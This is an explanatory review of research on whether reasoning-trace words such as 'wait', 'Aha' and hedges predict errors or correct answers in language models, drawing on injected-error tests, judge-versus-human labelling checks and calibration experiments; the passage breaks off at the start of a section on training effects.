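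Reinforcement learning doesn't always make models write "wait" more often, even when the base model already uses it. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own method, and the word's rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. In another experiment, they planted the word in a small model by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They had predicted that reinforcement learning would increase this rate, but after 400 steps the word didn't appear in a sample of about 3 million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A second run with a higher length limit gave nearly the same result, which rules out a mere preference for shorter answers as the cause. The planted word was only a way to open a sentence, so it may have vanished because it rarely led to a useful check,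 but the experiment doesn't settle this.

These findings weaken the inference in *DeepSeek-R1* but don't directly refute it, because Kou and colleagues didn't trace DeepSeek-V3-Base and their models were much smaller. Still, DeepSeek-V3-Base did write "wait" at least sometimes, so R1-Zero could easily be another case in which training increased the use of a word the base model already used. A rise in "wait" can't by itself show that a model has learned to reflect, since other models made larger gains in accuracy without the word.

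### The injected-error test

To find out what "wait" indicates, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of a correct solution to each problem and made a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and they recorded whether a reconsideration marker appeared within the next two sentences. A marker after an error is a hit, and a marker after correct steps is a false alarm. The test therefore measures whether the word signals a mistake, not whether the final answer is right.

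The table gives the results for OLMo-3 before and after RL-Zero training. The two approximate hit rates are calculated from the published d' and c.

| Wording counted | Stage | After an error | After correct steps | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reconsideration marker | Before | about 57% | 34.7% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Any reconsideration marker | After | about 78% | 37.8% | 1.09 | −0.24 |
| "Wait" only | Before | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
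| "Wait" only | After | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Kou and colleagues describe the trained model's markers as a more sensitive but more liberal alarm. The alarm is more sensitive because d' rose, and more liberal because c fell, meaning that the model now writes the markers more readily. A smoke detector with a better sensor and a lower trigger point would likewise catch more fires and go off more often over burnt toast.

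For "wait" alone, the likelihood ratio rose from about 2.4 to 2.9 after training, so each "wait" became slightly better evidence of an error. If errors were uncommon, most uses of "wait" would still be false alarms. For example, if one step in ten contained an error, then at the rates in the table "wait" would follow an error about 21% of the time before training and 24% after.

The researchers expected false alarms to rise without any gain in sensitivity, but sensitivity rose too. They had based their prediction on a theory from linguistics that words lose their meaning when they become very frequent, as "going to" lost its sense of movement when it came to mark the future.

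The shift also depends on how developers train the model. A sister model, OLMo-3 Think, had fine-tuning and preference training before reinforcement learning, and its criterion (c) barely moved, from −0.14 to −0.19. In a larger version, c rose slightly, from −0.20 to −0.05, so the model raised the alarm a little less readily.

Planted arithmetic slips may be easier to notice than a model's own mistakes. This fits the OLMo-2 results, in which the model corrected its own errors less often than planted ones, but those tests used only questions that the model had already failed.

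### When a model does the counting

Deciding whether a sentence really revises an earlier step takes more judgement than counting a word, and researchers often use another language model to do it. Kou and colleagues checked this practice on 60 sentences, some from the OLMo-3 base model and some from late in its RL-Zero training. Ten annotators with doctoral-level training agreed on a label for each sentence without seeing the models' labels.

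| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions at the base | Revisions late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First model judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second model judge (gpt-oss-20b) | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The first judge got the trend backwards. It marked many revisions in the base model's text where the human panel found almost none, so training appeared to halve them. Yet its agreement with the panel on individual sentences was respectable, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the second judge's was only a little higher, at 0.71. A judge can therefore agree fairly well with the panel on individual sentences and still reverse a trend if its mistakes are concentrated in one of the groups being compared. Sixty sentences is a small sample (the panel's 15.9% could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%), but it is enough to cast doubt on any count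 of "aha moments" by an unchecked model judge.

The same problem spoiled another experiment by Kou and colleagues, in which they inserted "Wait," after correct steps to test whether the word itself makes a model revise. The first judge counted more revisions after "Wait," than after a neutral "Next,", but a human check showed that it had found only about 27% of the real revisions. They treat the result as inconclusive.

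### Inherited words can still carry information

A word's origin doesn't determine whether it is a reliable signal. People learn "aha" from other people, and listeners can still learn something from hearing it. OLMo-3 got "wait" from its training data, yet by the end of RL-Zero training the word was almost three times as likely after a planted error as after correct steps. A word that emerged from reinforcement learning could still be unreliable, because that training rewards the whole answer and can reinforce a word that didn't contribute to it.

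The same word can also serve different purposes within one trace, so a simple count mixes different uses. *Oops, Wait* (2026) looks for the point where the probability a model assigns to its answer suddenly jumps. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while one after it generally introduces a double-check or a summary of a solution the model has already reached.

Kou and colleagues tested only reconsideration markers, so their results don't show whether a model writes "Aha" more often after a correct step than after a wrong one. Researchers could adapt the injected-error test to check this. They would have a model continue from a correct key step and from a tempting wrong one, then count how often it writes "Aha" after each.

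## Are answers more accurate after an apparent insight?

A model that writes "wait" more often after an error detects some of its errors, but it may still fail to fix them. The largest study of this question found that answers were right much less often when the reasoning trace contained an apparent insight. Most of that difference comes from the tasks and problems on which the insights appeared. Studies comparing a model's first answer with its final one have found small improvements instead. Nearly all of this work concerns changes of mind, which models usually signal with reconsideration markers. None of it measures how often an answer is right after "Aha" or "Found it!".

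### A million reasoning traces

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro looked for the kind of moment that DeepSeek had described in R1-Zero. They trained three small models with the same type of reinforcement learning and tested checkpoints (saved versions of the models) every 50 steps. They tested the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 500 maths problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, which involve sliding cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B only on the maths problems.

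At each checkpoint, a model attempted every problem eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly it chooses each token. This produced 723,200 traces from the smallest model and 160,000 from each of the others. These counts somewhat overstate the evidence, because the eight attempts at temperature 0 should be nearly identical.

The researchers counted a "reasoning shift" when a trace contained a cue phrase and the model then changed course, such as by rejecting an idea or switching method. Most of the cues were reconsideration markers such as "wait" and "scratch that". A few, such as "turns out" and "I now realize", come closer to discovery markers, but the results don't report them separately. GPT-4o judged whether the course had changed and counted doubtful cases as no shift. It agreed with the majority of human readers on 18 of 20 traces, although pairs of readers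 agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. Across all three models, 6.31% of traces contained a shift.

A formal "Aha!" moment had to meet three conditions, which apply to a problem q at a checkpoint k:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's chance of solving q was below a threshold δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of traces on q with a shift was below a threshold δ₂.
3. At checkpoint k, P(correct | q, shift) − P(correct | q) > δ₃.

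Each threshold defaulted to 0.125, or one attempt in eight. In one example, the crossword clue was "Front of ship; bend (3)". Seven of the eight attempts contained no shift and failed. In the eighth, the model wrote that the definition didn't fit, reconsidered the ship's front and answered BOW.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that such moments were extremely rare. In a search over different thresholds, they made up less than 0.6% of the problem and checkpoint pairs in maths and crosswords. But the definition almost guarantees this, since at the default threshold a single success in eight attempts at any earlier checkpoint disqualifies a problem for good. It picks out abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a much narrower idea than an insight that helps with one answer.

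The detector also seems not to have applied the third condition. In maths at a temperature of 0.7, only about 2% of the traces it flagged were right. The condition requires at least one of the eight attempts to contain a shift and succeed, so this figure should never fall below 12.5%. The broader count of shifts is therefore more informative.

### Why the pooled gap misleads

Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 2.57% of the time when the trace contained a shift and 16.44% of the time when it didn't. These figures pool three very different tasks. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published rates.

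| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift | Right with a shift | Right without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% (about 1,000) | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Maths | 320,000 | 2.6% (about 8,500) | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% (about 45,800) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 723,200 | 7.6% (about 55,300) | 2.57% | 16.44% |

About 83% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, compared with 41% of those without one. The model solved roughly one Rush Hour puzzle in 4,300 attempts, so Rush Hour traces were almost certain to be wrong whether or not they contained a shift.

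Suppose shifts made no difference, so that traces with a shift were as accurate as the others on the same task. About 2,770 of the maths traces with a shift would then be correct, along with about 100 of the crossword traces and almost none of the Rush Hour traces. That total is 5.2% of the 55,300, still far below 16.4%. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 percentage points in the pooled gap.

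Within maths, answers were still less likely to be right when the trace contained a shift. Shifts appeared in about 1.2% of right traces and 3.3% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.35, so a shift in maths resembles the "reversed" marker in the first section. In crosswords the ratio was about 2.3, so a shift went with a higher chance of a right answer.

The crossword result is not robust, however. At temperature 0, 36.6% of answers with a shift were right, compared with 8.3% of answers without one. At temperature 0.7, answers with a shift were right less often than the others (7.3% versus 11.8%). In a separate analysis of what appear to be the same 83,200 traces, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report that accuracy was 6.2 points lower with a shift, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

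The prompt may also have produced some of the apparent benefit. It included an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, and three solved clues as examples. One of these, "Shoe liner at home on fish", showed a failed attempt, a re-evaluation and the answer, INSOLE, and the same clue was in the test. In one trace that the researchers present as an "Aha!" moment, the model's re-evaluation copies the prompt almost word for word. The model attempted the INSOLE clue 640 times. Only about 200 crossword traces with a shift were right, so copying could account for many of them.

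### Comparing attempts at the same problem

In maths, shifts might simply be more common on hard problems. To test this, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro fitted a statistical model that gives each problem its own baseline, so that it in effect compares attempts at the same problem.

| Model | Right with a shift | Right without a shift | Raw gap (points) | Gap on the same problem (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
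| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

Controlling for the problem removes more than half of the gap for every model, and more than three quarters for Qwen2.5-7B. In crosswords, the same method leaves traces with a shift 3.3 points ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A gap of 5 to 8 points remains in maths. Shifts could cause it by leading a model away from a good approach, or they could appear mostly in attempts that are already going wrong, and even repair some of them. Comparing attempts at the same problem can't separate these possibilities, because an attempt that goes well from the start gives the model nothing to revise.

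In an invented example, a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 70 attempts it chooses the right method immediately and succeeds. The other 30 start badly. The model changes course in 10 of those and rescues 4, and the other 20 fail. Attempts with a change of course are therefore right 40% of the time, compared with 78% (70 of 90) for the rest, even though changing course helped four times and never did harm. The accuracy is lower because the model changes course only in attempts that started badly. The injected-error test in the previous section supports this reading, since OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more often when something had gone wrong.

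A length limit could widen the gap further. The maths prompt set a hard cap of 750 tokens (very roughly 3,000 characters), and a model that abandons one method and starts another is more likely to hit the cap before it reaches an answer. R1-Zero's correct maths answers were longer than 3,000 characters on average, so the cap may have been especially tight for models that reason at length.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior". If so, one might expect more of them when a model is uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

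H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every possible token v

Higher entropy was associated with more shifts in crosswords and Rush Hour but fewer in maths, where an increase of one standard deviation was associated with about 42% lower odds of a shift. The maths gap was also smaller in the most uncertain fifth of traces (7.4 points) than in the rest (22.9 points). Instability may explain some shifts, but it doesn't fit the maths results well.

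The study also covered DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, but its figures for how often R1's traces contain a shift are inconsistent. The main text reports shifts in 0.00% to 0.25% of maths traces, too few for stable estimates. The tables report 4.70% to 5.17%, with 997 shifts in 20,000 traces overall, so the text may be left over from an earlier version. According to the tables, R1 was right in 17% to 25% of traces with a shift and 53% to 56% of those without. This matches the pattern in the smaller models, but the study doesn't compare traces with and without a shift on the same problem for R1 or GPT-4o.

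### Telling a model to reconsider

Prompting a model to reconsider gives more direct evidence about causation, because the researchers control when the model reconsiders. After a first attempt, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried the model again with the same settings and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

| Model and task | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
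|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 32.2% | 40.6% | 50,574 | 23,500 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 5,380 | 5,004 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 0.02% | 0.04% | 100 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 55.1% | 61.1% | 2,156 | 1,309 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 44.2% | 40.0% | 27,106 | 36,439 |

The two Qwen models improved in maths, but Llama got worse. This undercuts the paper's statement that prompted reconsideration "reliably improves accuracy". Even for the smallest Qwen model, the second attempt replaced almost one right answer with a wrong one for every two wrong answers it corrected.

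The study reports no second attempt without the cue, so it can't show that the cue caused the improvement. Sampling another answer under the same conditions shouldn't raise average accuracy by 8 points, so something about the second query probably did help. But the added text also included an instruction to work step by step, which researchers often use to draw out more reasoning. The researchers tried three other cues on 500 maths problems, but those also included instructions to check carefully, restart systematically or work step by step. A second query with a neutral sentence, and another with the step-by-step instruction but no "wait", would show how much the expression of doubt contributes.

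Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 15.4 points in maths on the most uncertain fifth of attempts and 5.8 points on the rest. The uncertain attempts also had more room to improve, because only 19.7% were right the first time, compared with 35.9% of the others. With controls for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty barely predicted success on the second attempt in the full maths sample. It predicted success strongly in the smaller test of the three other cues, so the evidence for reconsidering only uncertain answers is mixed.

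When Qwen2.5-7B's first attempt at a temperature of 0.7 contained a shift, its second attempt was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 64.7% when the first had no shift. This gap is consistent with shifts being more common on hard problems. If the model could see its first attempt, the gap could also come from mistakes it carried over to the second.

### First answers and final answers

Guo and colleagues compared a model's reasoning before and after each candidate insight within a single trace. They used the insights that passed the filter described in the first section, which came from eleven models' attempts at 400 rebuses. At each point, they scored the current answer, the evidence the model used, and how well that evidence supported the answer. Each score ranged from 0 to 1, and the average of the three was the overall quality of the reasoning.

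One puzzle showed a large letter E with M and A inside it. Gemini 3.5 Flash first suggested "man-in-the-moon", then sounded out the letters again and arrived at "M, A in E", or Maine. The first answer scored 0 for correctness, 0.5 for use of the evidence and 0.5 for how well the evidence fitted the answer, an average of 0.33. The revised answer scored 1 on all three.

Across the eleven models, Guo and colleagues recorded 6,386 such insights. The shares below combine their counts for all models.

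| Outcome | What the model did | Share of insights |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | found a better state and kept it | 38% |
| Missed | found a better state but didn't keep it | 22% |
| Ineffective | adopted a change that left quality the same | 18% |
| Unresolved | found nothing better and adopted no change | 17% |
| Regressive | adopted a change that lowered quality | 5% |

Even after this filtering, well under half of the apparent insights led to lasting improvements in the reasoning. Harmful changes were rare. More often, a model found a better state and then dropped it. The share of better states dropped ranged from 7.7% for GPT-5.5 to 60.2% for Doubao 2.1 Pro. Doubao accounts for nearly half of all dropped states, and GPT-5.5's low figure is based on only 39 better states.

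The researchers also compared the first answer that a model clearly preferred with its final answer, which they could do for 2,304 of the 4,400 attempts. Summing their counts gives an accuracy of 32.3% for the first answers and 35.9% for the final ones. Models corrected 115 of 1,560 wrong answers (7%) and abandoned 33 of 744 right ones (4%).

Final answers were more accurate than first answers for all eleven models, but several gains were tiny. The gains ranged from 0.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 11.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 5 corrections in 44 traces. For five models, the 95% interval for the gain included zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected four wrong answers and replaced three correct ones with wrong ones, and one of its corrections only replaced an idiom with a closely related form.

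This comparison is fairer than the one between traces with and without a shift, because each trace serves as its own baseline. It is evidence against the idea that changes of mind mainly cause errors. It also shows how a real insight can still be a poor sign that the final answer is right. Of 250 traces in which Gemini 2.5 Flash started and finished with a wrong answer, 171 contained at least one functional insight, in which the model found better evidence or a more consistent explanation.

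Models also failed to act on problems they had identified. Depending on the model, 32.7% to 66.9% of traces with an explicitly stated conflict contained no functional insight afterwards. To test whether the earlier reasoning was interfering, Guo and colleagues stopped two Qwen models at the first conflict. Each model then continued with either its full earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence and the conflict.

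Without the earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer in 25.0% of cases, down from 56.7%, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 9.1%, down from 47.7%. But the share of wrong answers they corrected rose only from 10.0% to 18.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 11.4% to 15.9% for Qwen 3.8 Max, and those increases could be due to chance. Removing the reasoning also led to more errors when the models had been right. Earlier reasoning seems to make a model more likely to keep its first answer, but the models usually didn't reach the correct answer when they dropped a wrong one.

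Cue words alone were a rough guide to effective revisions. In 110 traces, human reviewers confirmed 62 effective revisions. A search for simple reflection cues found 48 of them, along with 37 false alarms. A cue marked an effective revision about 56% of the time in this sample, which the researchers had chosen to test their method.

Results from one kind of problem may also not transfer to another. In a small comparison, Guo and colleagues found 63 insights in 120 rebus traces but only 3 in 120 traces on MATH-500, the set of maths problems that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used. Rebuses often require a solver to abandon an obvious interpretation, while many maths problems can be solved by carrying out a familiar method correctly.

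Both studies are limited to the text that a model writes. In the rebus study, the researchers switched off several models' built-in reasoning and prompted those models to write out their reasoning in the output. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 105 characters of reasoning per puzzle and Kimi K3 about 19,200, so the researchers had far more to count in some models' output than in others'. A model may also change course without saying so, or describe a change that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

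### Measuring each step's effect on success

Another approach ignores the wording and measures whether a step makes success more likely. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the "potential" of a partial trace as the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there:

pot(partial trace) = P(final answer is correct | problem, partial trace)

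They estimated the chance of success before and after a step by having the model finish the trace 128 times from each point and counting the right answers. If 13 of the 128 continuations succeed before the step and 90 succeed after it, the step has raised the chance of success from about 10% to 70%.

The researchers examined traces that ended correctly on 2024 AIME problems, excluding problems that the model always solved. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of these traces showed the sharp rises that the researchers call insights, and 5% to 41% showed sharp falls, which they call tangents. Sharp rises were less common on the easier MATH-500 problems, at 19% to 30%.

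In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to find the dimensions of a box. Its chance of success fell when it tried an inequality that didn't lead to the exact answer. The chance rose when it found that two of the dimensions had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. These steps look like insights to a human reader, but the final rise came from simple arithmetic that the model often got wrong.

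Another sharp rise came at the word "corresponding". Without it, the model tended to continue with unnecessary calculations and then give wrong values. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that the word led the model to state concrete values, which was the right next step. An ordinary word that expresses no discovery can therefore change the outcome.

A sudden correct answer can also be luck. In up to 20% of the correct AIME traces, the chance of success stayed near zero until the very end, which the researchers attribute almost entirely to guessing. On one problem, Qwen3-0.6B answered 80 after a long passage that had nothing to do with that number. The answer was correct, but the model also wrote that its reasoning didn't support it.

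These results are good evidence that a single step can greatly raise a model's chance of success, but they don't show that apparent insights are usually right. The rates cover only traces that ended correctly, where the chance of success had to rise at some point, and the rise was often concentrated in a few steps. Bachmann and colleagues also measured how likely a model was to reach its eventual answer, right or wrong, as the trace progressed. The pattern was similar for right and wrong answers, and models sometimes settled on a wrong answer early.

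The same method could help distinguish between interpretations of shifts. Researchers could measure the chance of success just before a model writes "wait" or "Aha" and again after the change that follows. If the chance is already low before the word appears, the word is a sign of an existing problem. If the chance falls afterwards, the change probably did harm, and if it rises, the change helped.

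### Changes inside the model

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) looks for changes in a model's internal activity that accompany these turning points in the text. It uses probes, small programs that estimate from this activity which final answer the model is leaning towards and how strongly. The researchers counted reconsiderations, backtracks and "realizations", of which realizations are the closest to discovery markers.

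The analysis of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS used 514 traces on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The probe showed high confidence in 124 of them.

| Turning point | Per 1,000 steps, high-confidence traces | Per 1,000 steps, other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 43 | 68 |
| Realization | 2 | 12 |
| Backtrack | 7 | 16 |

All three turning points were less common when the probe showed high confidence, and *Reasoning Theater* takes this as a sign that they reflect real uncertainty. They also tended to follow internal changes. A reconsideration appeared within ten steps in 59% of cases when the probe's confidence had shifted by 20%, compared with 35% when it hadn't, and the other two showed a similar pattern. The pattern reversed on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a reader can't assume that a turning point in the text follows a change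 inside the model.

Realizations were six times as common in traces where the probe was less confident, although they were rare enough that the exact ratio is uncertain. If "Aha" follows the same pattern, it would tend to appear in traces where the answer was in doubt for at least part of the time. That doubt wouldn't make the answer wrong, since a real discovery also begins with not knowing. These rates don't measure whether the final answers were right.

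## Do confident and positive words predict correctness as well as doubtful ones?

In studies that count individual words, expressions of doubt signal wrong answers more consistently than expressions of confidence signal right ones. This may be more because models rarely express doubt than because of doubt itself. Most of the studies measure hedges, certainty markers or general tone, and none isolates discovery markers.

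### Words that accompany errors

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, collected reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.5% of the 4,428 maths problems in Omni-MATH, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 69.1%. On 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test covering many subjects, they got only 8.6% and 9.2% right, respectively. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may use confident, positive and doubtful words differently.

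For every word that appeared in at least 300 traces per model and test, the researchers calculated a relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = accuracy of answers whose trace contains the word ÷ accuracy of all answers

A value of 1 means that the word gives no information, and a value below 1 makes it a warning.

| Word in the trace | R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH | R1, HLE | Claude, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
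| "complexity" | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| "guess" | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| "stuck" | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| "hard" | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| "probably" | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

When R1 wrote "guess" while working on a maths problem, its answer was right only about 30% of the time. The HLE figures are much less certain because the models got few of those questions right. Claude's 0.81 for "stuck", for instance, has a margin of error of 0.32.

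Only "so" was associated with above-average accuracy in all four columns, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues think this was probably chance. "So" also isn't clearly a confident word. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) counted "boosters", words that strengthen a claim, and warns that "so", "right" and "well" have many other uses. Words such as "therefore", "equation" and "substitute" were also associated with higher accuracy on average, but they are typical of mathematical reasoning. Both models scored above their own average on HLE's maths questions, so these words may only indicate that a question is about maths.

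Trace length could partly explain why doubtful words predict errors. A long trace has more chances to include "stuck", and R1's accuracy on Omni-MATH fell by about 6% for every extra 1,000 words. Length can't be the whole explanation, because it had no clear relationship with accuracy on HLE, where the same words still tended to accompany errors. The models may also write "stuck" more often on hard problems, and the study didn't check this by comparing repeated answers to the same problem.

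The researchers also measured the share of sentences in each trace that contained a hedge. More hedging went with lower accuracy, but the correlations were weak:

| Model | Omni-MATH | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.14 | −0.04 |

Even the strongest of these explains only about 6% of the variation in correctness, and the weakest could be due to chance. The list of hedges was broad and included words such as "would" and "essentially", which may have weakened the result. The models hedged in about 20% of sentences on the harder test, compared with 10% on the easier one, which is a small increase given that their accuracy fell from about 70% to 9%.

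To study tone, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, rate the most positive and most negative moments in each trace and note which came first. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was highest when the tone was steady or rose slightly, and lower when it changed more in either direction. On HLE, tone made no difference to accuracy.

A large upward swing in tone can come from a burst of excitement or from a very negative low point. A trace that goes from "I'm completely stuck" to mild satisfaction could score the same as one that goes from neutral to jubilant. We therefore can't tell from the tone ratings whether the excitement or the earlier trouble was associated with the errors.

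The doubtful words were still useful for filtering out wrong answers. The researchers tried a rule that marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five words most closely linked to errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the rule scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on HLE, while the models' stated confidence, given as a percentage, scored 0.065 and 0.085. The researchers picked the words using results from both tests, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse on new questions.

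### Why confidence can carry less information

Most models sound confident by default. For *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested nine models on multiple-choice questions in 2023. The models included versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained words expressing certainty or doubt. The rest were plain statements such as "The answer is (A)". Preference training may be one cause, since reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

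Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedged response had been wrong, almost nine in ten wrong answers would have had no hedge. In the persuasion study, human advisers hedged about 40% more often than the models did.

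When nearly every answer sounds confident, a confident tone is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, and sounds confident in 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones.

| Tone | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 570 | 340 | 63% |
| Doubtful | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| All answers | 600 | 400 | 60% |

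A confident answer is only 3 percentage points more likely to be right than the average answer, while a doubtful one is 27 points less likely. Both rows describe the same 1,000 answers, so the model separates right from wrong equally well in each. Doubt is more informative here only because it is rarer. If a model hedged almost everything, its rare confident answers would be more informative.

The figures from Zhou and colleagues loosely fit this pattern. When they prompted models to express how certain they were, 20% of answers contained certainty markers and 14% contained hedges. Answers with certainty markers were right 53% of the time, and answers with hedges 32%. They also report that 17% of all wrong answers contained certainty markers, which implies an overall accuracy of roughly 45%. Answers with certainty markers were therefore about 8 points more accurate than average, and answers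 with hedges about 13 points less accurate.

Part of that gap may reflect which model was answering. Most of the nine models used certainty markers more often than hedges, but two of the smaller ones, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, hedged more. If those two were also less accurate, hedged answers would be wrong more often in the pooled data even if hedging didn't predict errors within any single model.

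Readers seem to treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of a model's answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it began with a certainty marker, and nearly as often when it began with a plain statement. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

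Discovery markers such as "Aha" or "Found it!" are much rarer than a generally confident tone, so despite this argument they could in principle be as informative as "stuck".

### Phrases linked to a model's confidence

Models don't always have low confidence in their answers when they use words that sound doubtful to a reader. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, studied seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each reasoning trace, they added the words "So, the answer is" and measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the option it chose. They used regression to find which sequences of one to five words went with higher or lower confidence.

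Several phrases that sound hesitant were associated with higher confidence. In a version of Qwen trained on R1's traces, these included "options hmm let", "answer wait let" and "option perhaps answer". Ozaki and colleagues also list "maybe" among the expressions that raise confidence. But "perhaps" by itself was associated with lower confidence, as were "stuck" and "really stuck". The short expressions that several models shared were closer to what a reader would expect, with "final answer" associated with higher confidence and "mistake" and "perhaps" with lower.

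Some of the results probably reflect the type of question. "Pythagorean theorem", "subtract" and "km upstream" were associated with low confidence, most likely because they appear in maths problems, which the researchers pooled with reading and common-sense questions. A phrase like "option perhaps answer" may be typical of questions where a model considers each option in turn.

Ozaki and colleagues ran a second regression to find phrases linked to correct answers, and these only partly overlapped with the phrases linked to confidence. Their account of the overlap is inconsistent. In the text, they give "correct answer wait let" as an example of a phrase linked to lower confidence and higher accuracy, but their results list it as the four-word phrase most strongly linked to higher confidence.

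To test whether the phrases raise confidence, the researchers told each model either to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to higher confidence in that model (suppression) or to use them (injection). They then measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. All seven models were already overconfident, so if the phrases do raise confidence, suppression should reduce the error and injection should increase it.

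| Model | Error: normal | Error: suppression | Error: injection | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: suppression | Accuracy: injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 62.7% | 63.0% | 61.6% |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0% | 55.3% | 49.6% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 79.5% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
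| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78.3% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 27.4% | 50.1% | 29.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66.0% | 65.4% | 24.5% |

Suppression reduced the error in six models, as predicted. Injection also reduced it in five, although the paper describes injection as making the models more overconfident. For R1 Qwen3, using the phrases and avoiding them had almost the same effect on calibration and accuracy. This suggests that much of the change came from receiving an extra instruction, regardless of its content.

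Phi-4 mini is the clearest case. With injected phrases meant to raise its confidence, its accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. Its calibration error was only 0.132, so its average confidence can't have been above about 38%, much lower than before. The phrases had apparently disrupted its reasoning instead.

The injection prompt asked for confident and decisive language as well as the listed phrases, so the test didn't isolate the effect of the phrases.

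Ozaki and colleagues ran a better test that needed no instruction. They made the phrases less likely by lowering the scores a model gives to the relevant tokens as it writes. A mild penalty improved calibration in several models and mostly preserved accuracy, while a complete ban sometimes reduced accuracy sharply. These results are reasonable evidence that wording can affect confidence, but they don't show that the phrases identified by the regression have an effect in a consistent direction.

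Confident wording supplied by researchers can also fail to improve accuracy. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers added the opening words of an answer to each question. Models were right 40% of the time when those words were "I'm certain" and 47% of the time when they were "I think".

### The effect of training

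*Oops, Wait* compares three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. R1-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples and s1.1-32B on about 1,000, while QwQ-32B had a larger but undisclosed amount of training. The researchers measured the average probability that a model gave to each word at the start of a new paragraph, then compared these averages between traces that ended in right answers and traces that ended in wrong ones.

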